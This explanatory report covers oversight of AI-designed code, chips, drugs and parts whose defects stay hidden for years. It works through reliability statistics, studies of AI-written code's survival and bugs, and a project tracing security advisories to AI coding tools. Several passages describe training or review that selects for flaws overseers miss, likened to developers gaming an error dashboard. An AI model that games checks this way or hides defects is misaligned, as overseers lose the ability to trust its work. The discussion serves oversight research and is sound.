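# Overseeing code, chips, drugs and machines designed by AI when defects may stay hidden for years

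## Why hidden defects in AI-made designs are hard to oversee

AI systems now write software, lay out computer chips, propose drug molecules and shape machine parts. The people who commission these designs usually read them, test them, release them and then watch for trouble. Some flaws go undetected for years despite these checks. A crack may grow slowly, or a security hole may remain in a program until somebody thinks of trying it. Meanwhile, the same AI system may produce hundreds more designs. Engineers knew about this problem long before AI, but AI increases the number of designs, and a few systems produce many of them.

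An *artifact* is a finished thing that people receive and use, such as a program, a chip layout, a molecule or a machine part. A *latent defect* is a flaw present at delivery that has not yet caused a visible failure, and *latency* is the time between delivery and discovery of the defect. A *specification* is a precise statement of what an artifact must do, which the artifact can be checked against. A *review regime* is the whole arrangement for checking artifacts before release and watching them afterwards. A *common-cause flaw* is one mistake that recurs across many artifacts because the same system designed them.

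Heartbleed, though made entirely by humans, is an example of a hidden defect. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free code library that much of the internet uses to encrypt traffic. One of OpenSSL's features lets a computer test a connection by sending a short message, stating the message's length, and getting the same message back. The programmer forgot to check that the stated length was correct. OpenSSL's *SECADV 20140407* (2014) explains that anyone could therefore ask for more than they had sent and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the other machine's memory. That memory could hold passwords and secret keys. A second developer reviewed the change and missed the mistake. According to *The Heartbleed Bug*, an account by engineers at the security firm Codenomicon who were among the flaw's discoverers, it entered the code in December 2011, went out in a release on 14 March 2012 and became public,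 together with a fix, on 7 April 2014. The flaw stayed hidden for a little over two years after its release, while the library did its ordinary work correctly.

### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

An artifact can be defective because it fails to meet its specification or because the specification didn't ask for what people needed. Heartbleed was the first kind of defect, since the code violated a sound specification. Leaded gasoline was the second kind. It made engines run more smoothly, as its makers wanted, but John Wentworth (2022) points out in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that the harm was not obvious and took a long time to appear. A laboratory that checked the fuel against a specification about engines would have passed it.

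More checking of the usual kind can, at least in principle, catch a missing length check, but it cannot catch a breach of a requirement that nobody wrote down. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every permitted input, cannot catch such a breach either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) add in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a proof covers a formal description of the product rather than the product itself.

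### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a design has an unknown probability p of failing in any one trial, and n independent trials produce no failure. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that this record leaves plausible, set the chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

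p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which matters only when n is small. For ten trials without a failure, the exact bound is 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%. Drug regulators rely on the rule because, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, a side effect that no trial patient suffered may still exist.

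For a machine that runs continuously, each hour can count as a trial, so the time it must run without failure in a test grows quickly as the reliability target gets stricter.

| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one unit | On 1,000 units at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
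| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The limit that engineers quote most often for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft is one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini show that this is not too strict. Even at that rate, a system used in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years has about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure, and it is likely to be one of many systems on board.

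NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same limit by a slightly different method. They took a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure. The expected wait is about 1.14 million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000, but budgets for such equipment rarely cover more than ten units.

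Littlewood and Strigini argue that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for a time t without failure, should give only even odds that it will run for another t without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of 9,000 more is one in ten. To give even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must either have watched a billion already or have had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

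Fixing faults as testing finds them does not solve this problem. Testers find and remove the most frequent faults early, so the remaining ones are rare and take longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No test programme on one machine will find such a fault, but with 10,000 copies in use it would appear about twice a year.

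All these calculations assume that the trials resemble later use, which was not true of Heartbleed. Normal software states the true length of its messages, so two years of normal traffic provided an enormous number of trials but no evidence about what a message with a false length would do.

### The arithmetic of delay

If an AI system produces 100 designs a year and a certain kind of flaw takes four years to show, about 400 designs will be in use when the first warning comes. That number is the rate of design multiplied by the time the flaw stays hidden. A system that works ten times as fast will have about 4,000 in use by then, because designing faster doesn't make defects appear sooner.

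If each of the 400 designs has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, about four will be. If the system makes the same mistake every time, all 400 may be flawed. If there is a 1% chance that the system repeats a mistake in every design and a 99% chance that it has no such flaw, the expected number of flawed designs is still four, but the actual number is either zero or 400. An operator who can replace four parts in a year may be unable to replace 400. A single confirmed case does at least give the operator reason to suspect every other design from the same system and start checking them at once.

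The figure of 400 also depends on the flaw taking a fixed time to cause a failure, as it might with a material that ages steadily. If all the designs instead share a flaw that causes failures at random, after four years on average, there is an even chance that one of them fails within about three months, when only about 24 are in use. Wide use can therefore give early warning, but only if the failure is visible and somebody connects it with the design. OpenSSL was in use across a large part of the web, but according to *The Heartbleed Bug*, an attack left nothing abnormal in a server's logs.

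Delay also makes a prolific designer's track record a weaker reason to trust it. After six years the system in the example has delivered 600 designs, but only the 200 oldest have been in use long enough for a four-year flaw to show. If none has failed, the rule of three puts the share of flawed designs below 1.5%, rather than the 0.5% that counting all 600 would give. The bound holds only if the designs are independent trials and the system stayed the same throughout, but its developer may have replaced the underlying model several times in those six years.

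The closest evidence on how often designs from one source fail together comes from human programmers. Engineers once hoped to make very reliable software by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of this idea, an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. One reason, Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so different programmers are likely to make mistakes on the same ones.

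The experiment is only a loose comparison, because it had many people write the same program, whereas one AI system writes many programs. Still, if people working separately share that many mistakes, it would be rash to assume that designs from a single trained model don't. Butler and Finelli also show how easily testers can miss shared failures. If versions fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably reveal no joint failures. The tester may then conclude that the versions fail independently, even though they fail together about a thousand times as often as independence implies.

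### Feedback that comes too late

Many AI models learn partly by reinforcement, a training process that scores what the model produces and makes high-scoring output more likely. A design gets its score at or before delivery, when the tests pass or a person approves the work, so a failure four years later does not change the score. If a sound design and one that will eventually crack would both pass, the score does not favour the sound one, and training will push the model towards the flawed one if it is easier to find. A developer could use the failure to train a later model, but this requires a record of which model made the design and does not fix designs already in use.

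Wentworth makes a more general argument about this kind of broken feedback. The essay is about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and its concern is human extinction, but the mechanisms it describes are ordinary. Most engineering works by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Wentworth reasons that people will probably cope where that loop works for AI, so most of the danger lies in the cases where it fails, and those are the ones to work on.

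Oversight can fail by causing problems to be hidden. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off. In Wentworth's view, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores a model's output using people's judgements, has the same structure. It fixes some problems but also selects for mistakes that people overlook, even if no person or machine intends to conceal anything.

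A danger can also stay hidden because nobody asks the right question. In a second story, a future AI model designs a cheap fusion generator that works exactly as its user hoped. The user shares the plans, and people realise only later that the design can easily be converted into a bomb. Leaded gasoline is the historical counterpart, and the example closest to a latent defect, because a test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal the harm.

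The best reply for people who run a review regime is Beren Millidge's *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022). Millidge argues that people can change whether the loop of testing and adjusting a system works, and that making the loop safer is likely to be much easier than getting everything right without one. Repeatedly adjusting a system until it passes resembles a problem in statistics, where a researcher who runs enough tests will get a positive result by luck. If a check wrongly passes 5% of defective designs, a system that submits 20 defective designs has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of attempts, here to 0.25% each, which lowers the overall chance to about 5%. Millidge similarly proposes closer scrutiny for models that have gone through more rounds of adjustment,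 and a set of checks that developers never train against, with an agreement to stop everything if any of them detects a problem.

Holding back a check works well for cases like the executive's dashboard but less well for cases like leaded gasoline, because the check must still be able to detect the defect when developers run it.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) concedes more to Wentworth and disputes only the certainty. Harms gives a very careful group a roughly 11% chance of successfully improving an AI system that already accepts correction fairly well, arguing that other fields make progress despite similar obstacles. Wentworth answered that they mostly do not. On this view, fields that progress have some outside source of correction, such as a market in which enough customers can recognise a bad product. Customers cannot recognise a fault that has not yet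 appeared, so a long latency removes that source of correction.

### Is checking easier than making?

Much of the hope for overseeing AI-made designs rests on the idea that checking a thing takes less skill and effort than making it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of sudoku and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though anybody can quickly see whether it works. Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* applies the idea to programs too large for people to review well. People are poor at finding subtle bugs, but if a second AI model points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it.

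Sceptics answer that checking is unusually easy in such examples. Sudoku belongs to a class of problems that mathematicians define by how easy it is to check a solution. For other problems, checking can be harder than producing a solution. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it stops. Software buyers face a milder version of this problem, because stating precisely what a program should do can take as much work as writing it. Defenders of the idea reasonably respond that a buyer need not be able to judge every possible design, and can reject any that is hard to check and ask for a simpler one. That works as long as the buyer knows which properties to insist on.

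Confirming a warning can also be difficult. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who has never seen gunpowder. One adviser tells him that a powder will explode, and another tells him that it grants visions. The lord lacks the background to judge between them, and hearing them debate would not give it to him. A software bug is easier to confirm because the reviewer can usually run the program and watch it fail.

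Defects that stay hidden for years are hard to oversee because nearly all the easy checks test only how a design behaves now. Anyone could see in 2012 that OpenSSL encrypted traffic, just as anyone can see that a website loads. If an AI reviewer warns that a seal will leak in its eighth year, a person can confirm the warning quickly only with a trustworthy theory of how seals age, or with an accelerated test whose results match real ageing. Some branches of engineering have such theories or tests, but without them, a person has to wait eight years to find out whether the warning was right.

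## What happened to AI-written code after it was merged

Software is a good place to look for late defects because public projects keep a record of every change. Each recorded change, with its author and date, is a *commit*, and the project's code and history together form its *repository*. Contributors usually bundle commits into a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers either reject or *merge* into the main version. Since 2025, many pull requests have come from *coding agents*, AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps with little human input. Researchers can identify the agents' changes and trace what later happened to them.

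Researchers have so far mostly measured how long known kinds of problems stay in AI-written code and how long the code lasts before somebody edits it. Both are indirect ways to look for latent defects, and they give different impressions of AI-written code.

### Following warnings to the latest version

The largest of these studies, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), followed about 302,600 commits by five AI tools in 6,299 repositories on GitHub, the main website where programmers share code. These figures come from the paper's latest version, dated October 2026. An earlier version covered about 304,000 commits and gave slightly different results.

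The researchers first identified the AI's commits by the traces that coding tools leave. Some tools make commits under their own account name or email address, and others add a line to the commit message naming the AI as co-author. The researchers searched public records from January 2024 to March 2026 for these traces, kept repositories with at least 100 stars, and then searched each repository's full history. They tried to check 100 of the commits by hand and confirmed 99, but could not check the last one because its repository had disappeared.

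The researchers next used *static analysis*, which automatically inspects source code for known bad patterns without running it. A checker might warn that a program never uses one of its variables, or that it puts untrusted text straight into a database command. For each commit, the researchers ran such checkers on the affected files from just before and just after the change. If a warning appeared only afterwards, on a line that the commit had changed, they counted it as an issue that the AI had introduced. If a warning disappeared, they counted it as fixed.

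Finally, they ran the same checkers on the latest version of each file. Lines move as a file grows, so they searched for the same warning next to the same surrounding code, and they followed renamed files. They counted an issue as surviving if they found it again.

| Type of issue | Typical example | Issues introduced | Share of all issues | Commits responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell | Code that silently ignores every error | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
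| Correctness | Using a variable that the program never defines | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security | Building a file path from unchecked input | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |

A *code smell* makes code harder to understand or maintain but doesn't necessarily make it fail. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue of any type, and those commits averaged about 17 issues each. The share of commits with an issue ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Google's Gemini, though developers may have given the tools different kinds of work. The AI tools also removed slightly more code smells from existing code than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

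Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code. This share was 24.2% in the earlier version of the paper.

Some of the issues caused obvious failures and still took weeks to fix. In librealsense, a code library from Intel, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program crashed when it reached that line. A maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later. A similar mistake by Devin, an agent that teams can give whole tasks to, lasted 42 days in a program called Firecrawl. Less obvious problems can last longer. In December 2024, Devin added a network request with no time limit, which could leave a program waiting forever if the other computer never responded. The request was still there when the researchers checked the latest version more than a year later.

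Issues more than nine months old were about as likely to still be present (22.8%) as those less than three months old (21.3%). If developers removed issues at a steady rate, a smaller share of the older ones would remain, so they may fix most issues soon after the merge and rarely return to the rest. The older issues also came from earlier tools and perhaps from different projects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

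The 22.7% is a rough figure. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, they judged about 14% of the warnings to be false alarms, and the automatic method was wrong about whether the issue had survived in about 15% of cases. The method also counted an issue as resolved if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file for an unrelated reason. More importantly, the study has no human comparison group. Liu and colleagues left one out because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so it is difficult to identify code that only people wrote. The results therefore can't show whether people would have introduced fewer issues or fixed them sooner.

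Static analysis also has a more basic limit as evidence about hidden defects, because it compares code with predefined patterns and doesn't check whether a program does what it is meant to do. If an agent wrote a tidy payroll program that applied last year's tax rates, the checker would give no warning, although every payslip would be wrong. The checker may also flag hundreds of harmless unused variables. Nearly nine in ten of the issues in this study were code smells, so the survival rate mostly reflects how long developers tolerate untidy code.

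### How long the code itself lasts

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked the code itself to test the fear that agents write disposable code, which developers merge quickly and soon have to rewrite. This fear came from a report by the company GitClear, which found that programmers were undoing or revising more of their code within two weeks as AI assistants spread.

The researchers took 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. They followed each line until somebody changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, which gave every line at least five months to change. Some projects rewrite their code much more often than others, so they compared agents' lines only with human lines in the same repository.

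By the end, 28.0% of the agents' lines had changed, compared with 34.5% of the human lines. At any given moment, an agent's line was about 17% less likely to change than a human one (a *hazard ratio* of 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.93). The two groups did not differ in the first two weeks, the period that had worried GitClear. The gap opened later, and after 90 days the ratio was 0.65.

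This result depends on whether one counts pull requests or lines. Rahman and colleagues gave every pull request equal weight, and they explain why with an invented example. A project merges 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 each add ten lines that nobody touches. Within a week, 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests have. When the researchers weighted every line in their own data equally, the ratio moved to 0.91 and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

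In November 2026, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab followed up with *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, which tested how much the choice of analysis matters by analysing the same code in 88 ways. Half the analyses covered Devin, and half covered agents that a developer supervises more closely, such as Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. In 24 of the 44 analyses of the more closely supervised agents, they found that the agents' code lasted longer than human code. In 19 they found no difference, and in one they found that developers changed the agents' code sooner. Most of the effect came from Copilot.

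When the researchers treated every line of code as an independent trial, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But a single commit often changes many lines, so lines in one project tend to change together. When the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 comparisons still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. The researchers could compare code within the same repository for only 31 projects, too few to detect a difference smaller than threefold.

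These studies give good reason to doubt that agents' code is disposable. They provide weaker evidence that it lasts longer than human code, and they provide no evidence that longer-lasting code is better.

### Does anybody own the code?

Developers might leave an agent's code alone because nobody feels that it is theirs. A programmer who wrote a function remembers how it works and will return to improve it, but there may be nobody who does this for a function that an agent wrote. If so, the code's long survival would be a bad sign, because nobody would be looking for the defects.

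Two findings count against this explanation. If it were right, Devin's code should last longest, since teams hand it whole tasks and nobody is closely involved in the writing. But over the whole period, Devin's code lasted about as long as human code, while the supervised agents' code lasted longer. In the follow-up study, Rahman and colleagues found that humans made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code.

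In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues suggest almost the opposite explanation. A developer who starts a Copilot task and reviews the result may feel responsible for it, and code with a clear owner may need fewer corrections. They present this as a conjecture because they didn't measure ownership. There are also more mundane explanations in their data. More of the supervised agents' lines were in test files, which developers change less often, and differences between the files that agents and people worked on explained about a quarter of the overall gap. Timing also matters, because many of the Devin pull requests were older. Among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025, Devin's code lasted longer than human code too.

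Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* that an average of about 28 days passed before a second developer changed code written with AI, compared with 11 days for human code. The original developers may have been looking after the AI-written code, or their colleagues may have been avoiding it. Finding out which would require asking them, and Rahman and colleagues are considering such a survey.

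### How often later changes fix bugs

Developers may change old code to fix a problem or for healthy reasons, such as adding a feature, so researchers sort later commits by purpose. In *Will It Survive?*, 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code were bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for human code. The researchers considered this difference negligible.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and found a larger difference. Like Rahman and colleagues, they found no sign that developers changed agents' lines much sooner overall. But developers made corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, to agents' lines at a rate 49% higher than for human lines, with a wide confidence interval of 5% to 112%. The absolute difference is small. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7%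 of the human lines.

They also ran security checkers on each commit. Per line of code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as people did, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. The problems seemed to spread beyond the agents' own work. When the agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a bug fix were about 8% higher.

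Sorting thousands of commits by purpose is difficult. The usual method is to search commit messages for words such as "fix". In one project, a commit with the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" changed only the formatting of 128 lines that Devin had written, but a keyword search counts it as a bug fix.

In their follow-up, Rahman and colleagues tested several ways of sorting commits against 618 that people had labelled by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, keyword rules scored 0.38 and three AI language models scored about 0.7, roughly the same as two people agreeing with each other. After correcting for the models' errors, they estimated that bug fixes made up about 24% of changes for supervised agents, Devin and humans alike. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the higher rate of bug fixes depended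 on how they sorted the commits.

That doesn't refute Xia and Miller, whose sorting rules were much better than a plain keyword search and agreed with a person's labels at 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits. They also followed code for longer and into 2026. In the commits that Rahman and colleagues labelled by hand, bug fixes were more common for supervised agents' code (28.1%) than for human code (21.1%), but this difference did not appear in the much larger set not labelled by hand. They also cite Takerngsaksiri and others, who found that 3.68% of agents' pull requests needed a follow-up fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of human ones. It therefore seems more likely than not that agents' code has modestly more bugs than human code, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

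Part of the uncertainty comes from unlabeled AI code. Suppose agents' code needs 50% more bug fixes than human code, and AI wrote a third of the code that a study counts as human. If that third is as buggy as the agents' code, the supposedly human group will need about 17% more fixes than purely human code would, and the study will find a gap of only 29%. Datasets can also credit agents with human work. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 pull requests that a dataset had credited to agents and found that people had written all the substantial changes in 6% of them and had shared the work in another 22%.

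Review before merging may matter as much as who wrote the code. In Xia and Miller's data, agents' code tended to change sooner, relative to human code, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. Each increase of ten percentage points in that share went with a rise of about 6%. But the result was barely significant, and together the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the differences between projects.

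### Comparing AI code with human code directly

Other researchers have compared samples of AI and human code without following them over time. The larger of two such comparisons is *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025). The researchers took about 507,000 functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) from public projects and had three AI models write a new version of each from its written description. They then ran static analysis on the human and AI versions.

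Security was worse in the AI versions. The checker found a possible vulnerability in 6,660 of the 221,795 Java functions written by humans, and in 13,620 to 43,386 of the AI versions, depending on the model. The results for other defects were mixed. In Python, the checker gave 429,247 warnings about the human code and 185,110 about ChatGPT's. But almost half of the human warnings came from one rule against using parts of a program that its author meant to keep internal, and experienced programmers often break this rule deliberately. Without it, the human total falls to about 227,000.

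The warnings also suggest how common-cause flaws can arise, because each model repeated its own patterns on a large scale. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote Python functions that ignored some of their inputs, which produced 213,264 warnings, more than a third of the warnings for its code. An ignored input is usually harmless and easy for a checker to spot, but a subtler flaw could recur just as often without any rule to catch it.

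These results are now mainly of historical interest. The ChatGPT model dates from April 2023, and all three models wrote isolated functions that nobody had reviewed, edited or tested in a real project.

Mao and colleagues studied code that developers had kept. They searched GitHub for comments crediting an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched each AI function or file with human code of similar size from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI. This largely avoids counting unmarked AI code as human, but the human code is older.

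The AI and human code had very similar structures. A security checker gave fewer warnings about the AI code, 10.04 per thousand lines compared with 13.56 for human code. More than half of that gap came from code that did nothing useful, such as variables set but never read. The rate of serious warnings was almost the same in both groups, though higher for AI in some programming languages and lower in others. This conflicts with Xia and Miller's finding of more serious warnings in agents' code. The two studies used different checkers and looked at different kinds of AI use. A developer who pastes in a function and credits ChatGPT has probably read it, while an agent may change a whole project at once.

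Mao and colleagues found that the AI code needed little more attention than the human code in the first week after a commit. Over 30 and 90 days, it received more follow-up changes and took longer to settle, a difference that a one-week evaluation would have missed. Most of the difference came from a few commits that developers revised repeatedly.

The best evidence in AI's favour comes from an experiment, *Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025), in which developers wrote code with or without an AI assistant and other developers then changed it by hand. This design avoids a problem with studies of existing projects, which can't fully separate the effect of AI from the kind of work that developers choose to give it. The earlier use of AI made no clear difference to the developers who changed the code. At most, one measure of code quality improved slightly in one subgroup.

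The experiment is a good reason not to assume that AI makes code harder to maintain. But it tested assistants working alongside a programmer, not agents working mostly alone, and it covered individual files rather than the design of large systems. The researchers also noted that AI assistants had become far more capable within half a year of the experiment. Code that is easy to change can also contain a fault that nobody has noticed.

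In September 2026, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues published the plan for a larger comparison, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, before collecting any results. They will select from about 628,000 past requests for changes in 450 established software projects. For each request selected, they will restore the project to its state just before a human programmer handled the request, ask an AI agent to do the same job, and compare the two solutions. They will use only human changes from before 2021, so agents can't have written them.

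This will give each AI solution a fair human counterpart, which Liu and colleagues' study lacked. The researchers also want to estimate whether problems build up faster over successive releases when agents do the work. They will add up the differences between the agent's and the human's solutions and apply the total to the project's real history. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the differences accumulate additively. The agent always starts from code that people wrote, so it never has to build on its own earlier mistakes. The researchers have also left out measures that mainly concern security or reliability, so the results will be about how easy the code is to maintain rather than how often it fails.

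### Most AI code is still young

Code that nobody has changed may still contain undiscovered defects. Rahman and colleagues recognised this problem in *Will It Survive?* and tried to test for it. They reasoned that if defects in agents' code took longer to appear, bug fixes would make up a larger share of the later changes, and they saw no sign of this. But the test can only count defects that somebody found before the end of 2025. If they had studied OpenSSL while the Heartbleed bug was still hidden in it, they would have counted the faulty lines as survivors, unless somebody had edited them for another reason.

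Longer studies will help, but the rapid growth of AI-written code makes its average age misleadingly low. In Liu and colleagues' data, which go back to January 2024, almost half of the commits were less than three months old when the researchers checked what had survived, and only about 6% were more than nine months old. Even if every commit in the data contained a flaw like Heartbleed, very few of those flaws would have had time to come to light.

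## Tracing published security flaws back to AI coding tools

Researchers can start with security flaws already found and trace them back to their origin, instead of following AI-written code until a defect appears. The Systems Software & Security Lab at Georgia Tech in Atlanta does this in its Vibe Security Radar project. The name comes from *vibe coding*, which means letting an AI tool write a program and barely reading the result.

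The project starts from security advisories, which are public notices that describe a flaw and list the affected software versions. Many advisories have a number in the *CVE* catalogue, the public list of known security vulnerabilities. The project covers advisories from 1 May 2025 onwards.

### From an advisory to the faulty commit

One of the radar's cases is CVE-2026-30924, a flaw in qui, a program for managing file downloads through a web browser. Browsers normally stop one website from reading a user's data on another, unless the second site lists the first as trusted. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-30924* (2026), qui treated every website as trusted and accepted requests that used the login of whoever was browsing. The flaw would not have stopped qui from managing downloads correctly, but if an attacker lured a logged-in user to a malicious page, the page could steal passwords and keys.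 It could also take over the whole system through a qui feature that runs other programs, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-30924* (2026).

The radar's software collects such advisories from several public databases and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. For qui, the Go Vulnerability Database's *GO-2026-4774* (2026) links to the fix. If no database links to a fix, the software searches GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's number.

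The software then looks for where the faulty lines came from. Git, the system most projects use to record changes, has a command, *git blame*, that shows which commit last changed each line of a file. The software runs it on the code that the fix changed, and this usually identifies one or more suspect commits. Some projects combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, so the software also retrieves the original commits from GitHub.

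Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* then checks each suspect commit for an AI tool's signature, the same kind of trace Liu and colleagues used to identify AI commits. Its method page lists 40 tools whose signatures it can recognise. For the qui flaw, it names Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which means it found Claude Code's signature on a suspect commit.

An AI tool's signature on the last commit to change a flawed line does not prove that the tool caused the flaw. The tool might only have reformatted a line that a person got wrong years earlier. Language models therefore study the fix to work out what the flaw was, then judge whether the suspect commit introduced it. In the version Georgia Tech SSLab describes in the project's code repository, one model first discards clearly unrelated cases, then an AI agent investigates the rest by reading files and searching the commit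 history. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 confirmed the qui case.

The signature must also be on the commit that introduced the flaw, because AI tools now help fix flaws too. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) linked AI tools to fixes for flaws in 469 advisories across 189 repositories. Counting every advisory with an AI signature on any related commit would mean blaming the tools for flaws they helped fix.

Finding the exact origin of a flaw is difficult even without asking whether AI was involved. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) tested an earlier method that picks the commit git blame points to most often. The method's creators had reported 96% accuracy, but it was right only about 40% of the time when checked against origins that maintainers and researchers had identified by hand. The radar's language models can reject a wrongly chosen commit but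 may still fail to find the one that introduced the flaw.

### Why the count is probably too low

The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that the team had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories by 20 March 2026. The dashboard showed 78 among 46,831 by 24 March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* (2026) rates 14 of the first 74 cases as critical and 25 as high-severity.

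The 78 cases are 0.17% of all the advisories, but the software could trace an advisory to an author, human or AI, only when it had a fix to work from. It had one for about 11,200 advisories (24%), and the 78 cases are about 0.7% of those.

Even that share leaves out AI-written code without a signature. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, cites OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant built largely by vibe coding. It had more than 300 security advisories, but its developers had removed most traces of AI tools from its history, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. From projects like this, Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times the confirmed one, or roughly 400 to 700 cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

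That estimate is very rough, since OpenClaw is an extreme case and other projects may remove fewer signatures. The team also calls its count a strict lower bound, which is slightly too strong because the language models may wrongly attribute some flaws to AI, and the team itself warns of possible errors. Still, the count probably misses many more cases in unsigned code than it wrongly includes.

Missing signatures also distort comparisons between tools. Suppose two tools each cause 100 published flaws, but one signs every commit and the other signs one in ten. The radar would list about 100 flaws for the first and 10 for the second. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code always leaves a signature, while Copilot's inline code suggestions leave none. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March 2026 and Copilot for four. Claude Code was also very widely used, so these counts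 are weak evidence of which tool writes safer code. If buyers ranked tools by these counts, developers would benefit from hiding their tools' work.

One alternative is to recognise AI-written code by its style. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) applied this method to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs, and the Georgia Tech team is building its own version. This could catch unsigned code, but it relies on a statistical guess instead of a visible signature, and it may become less reliable as the coding styles of models and programmers change.

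### How long flaws last in human-written code

Better detection would not reveal flaws that nobody has found yet. The record of human-written software is the best guide to how many there might be. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied 11 large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the Firefox browser and OpenSSL. For 5,436 CVEs, they estimated the time between the commit that introduced the flaw and the commit that fixed it. The average was 1,501 days, or just over four years, and the median was just under three years. Project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to more than seven in OpenSSL and almost nine in Tcpdump, a network tool.

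The researchers couldn't reliably identify the exact origin of each flaw, so they averaged the dates of all the commits that git blame pointed to, giving more weight to those it pointed to more often. A single estimate could be wrong by years, but the errors mostly cancelled out over a large sample. For 1,171 flaws with known origins, the method overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days.

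The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, as they would if people were equally likely to find any remaining flaw in a given year, however long it had been there. An average lifetime of 1,501 days implies about a 22% chance of finding each remaining flaw each year. Developers fixed a tenth of the flaws within 188 days and a fifth within 376 days, but a tenth lasted more than nine and a half years.

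These lifetimes are slightly longer than latency as defined here, because they include the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. But the study could include only flaws that somebody found, and those still hidden may last much longer.

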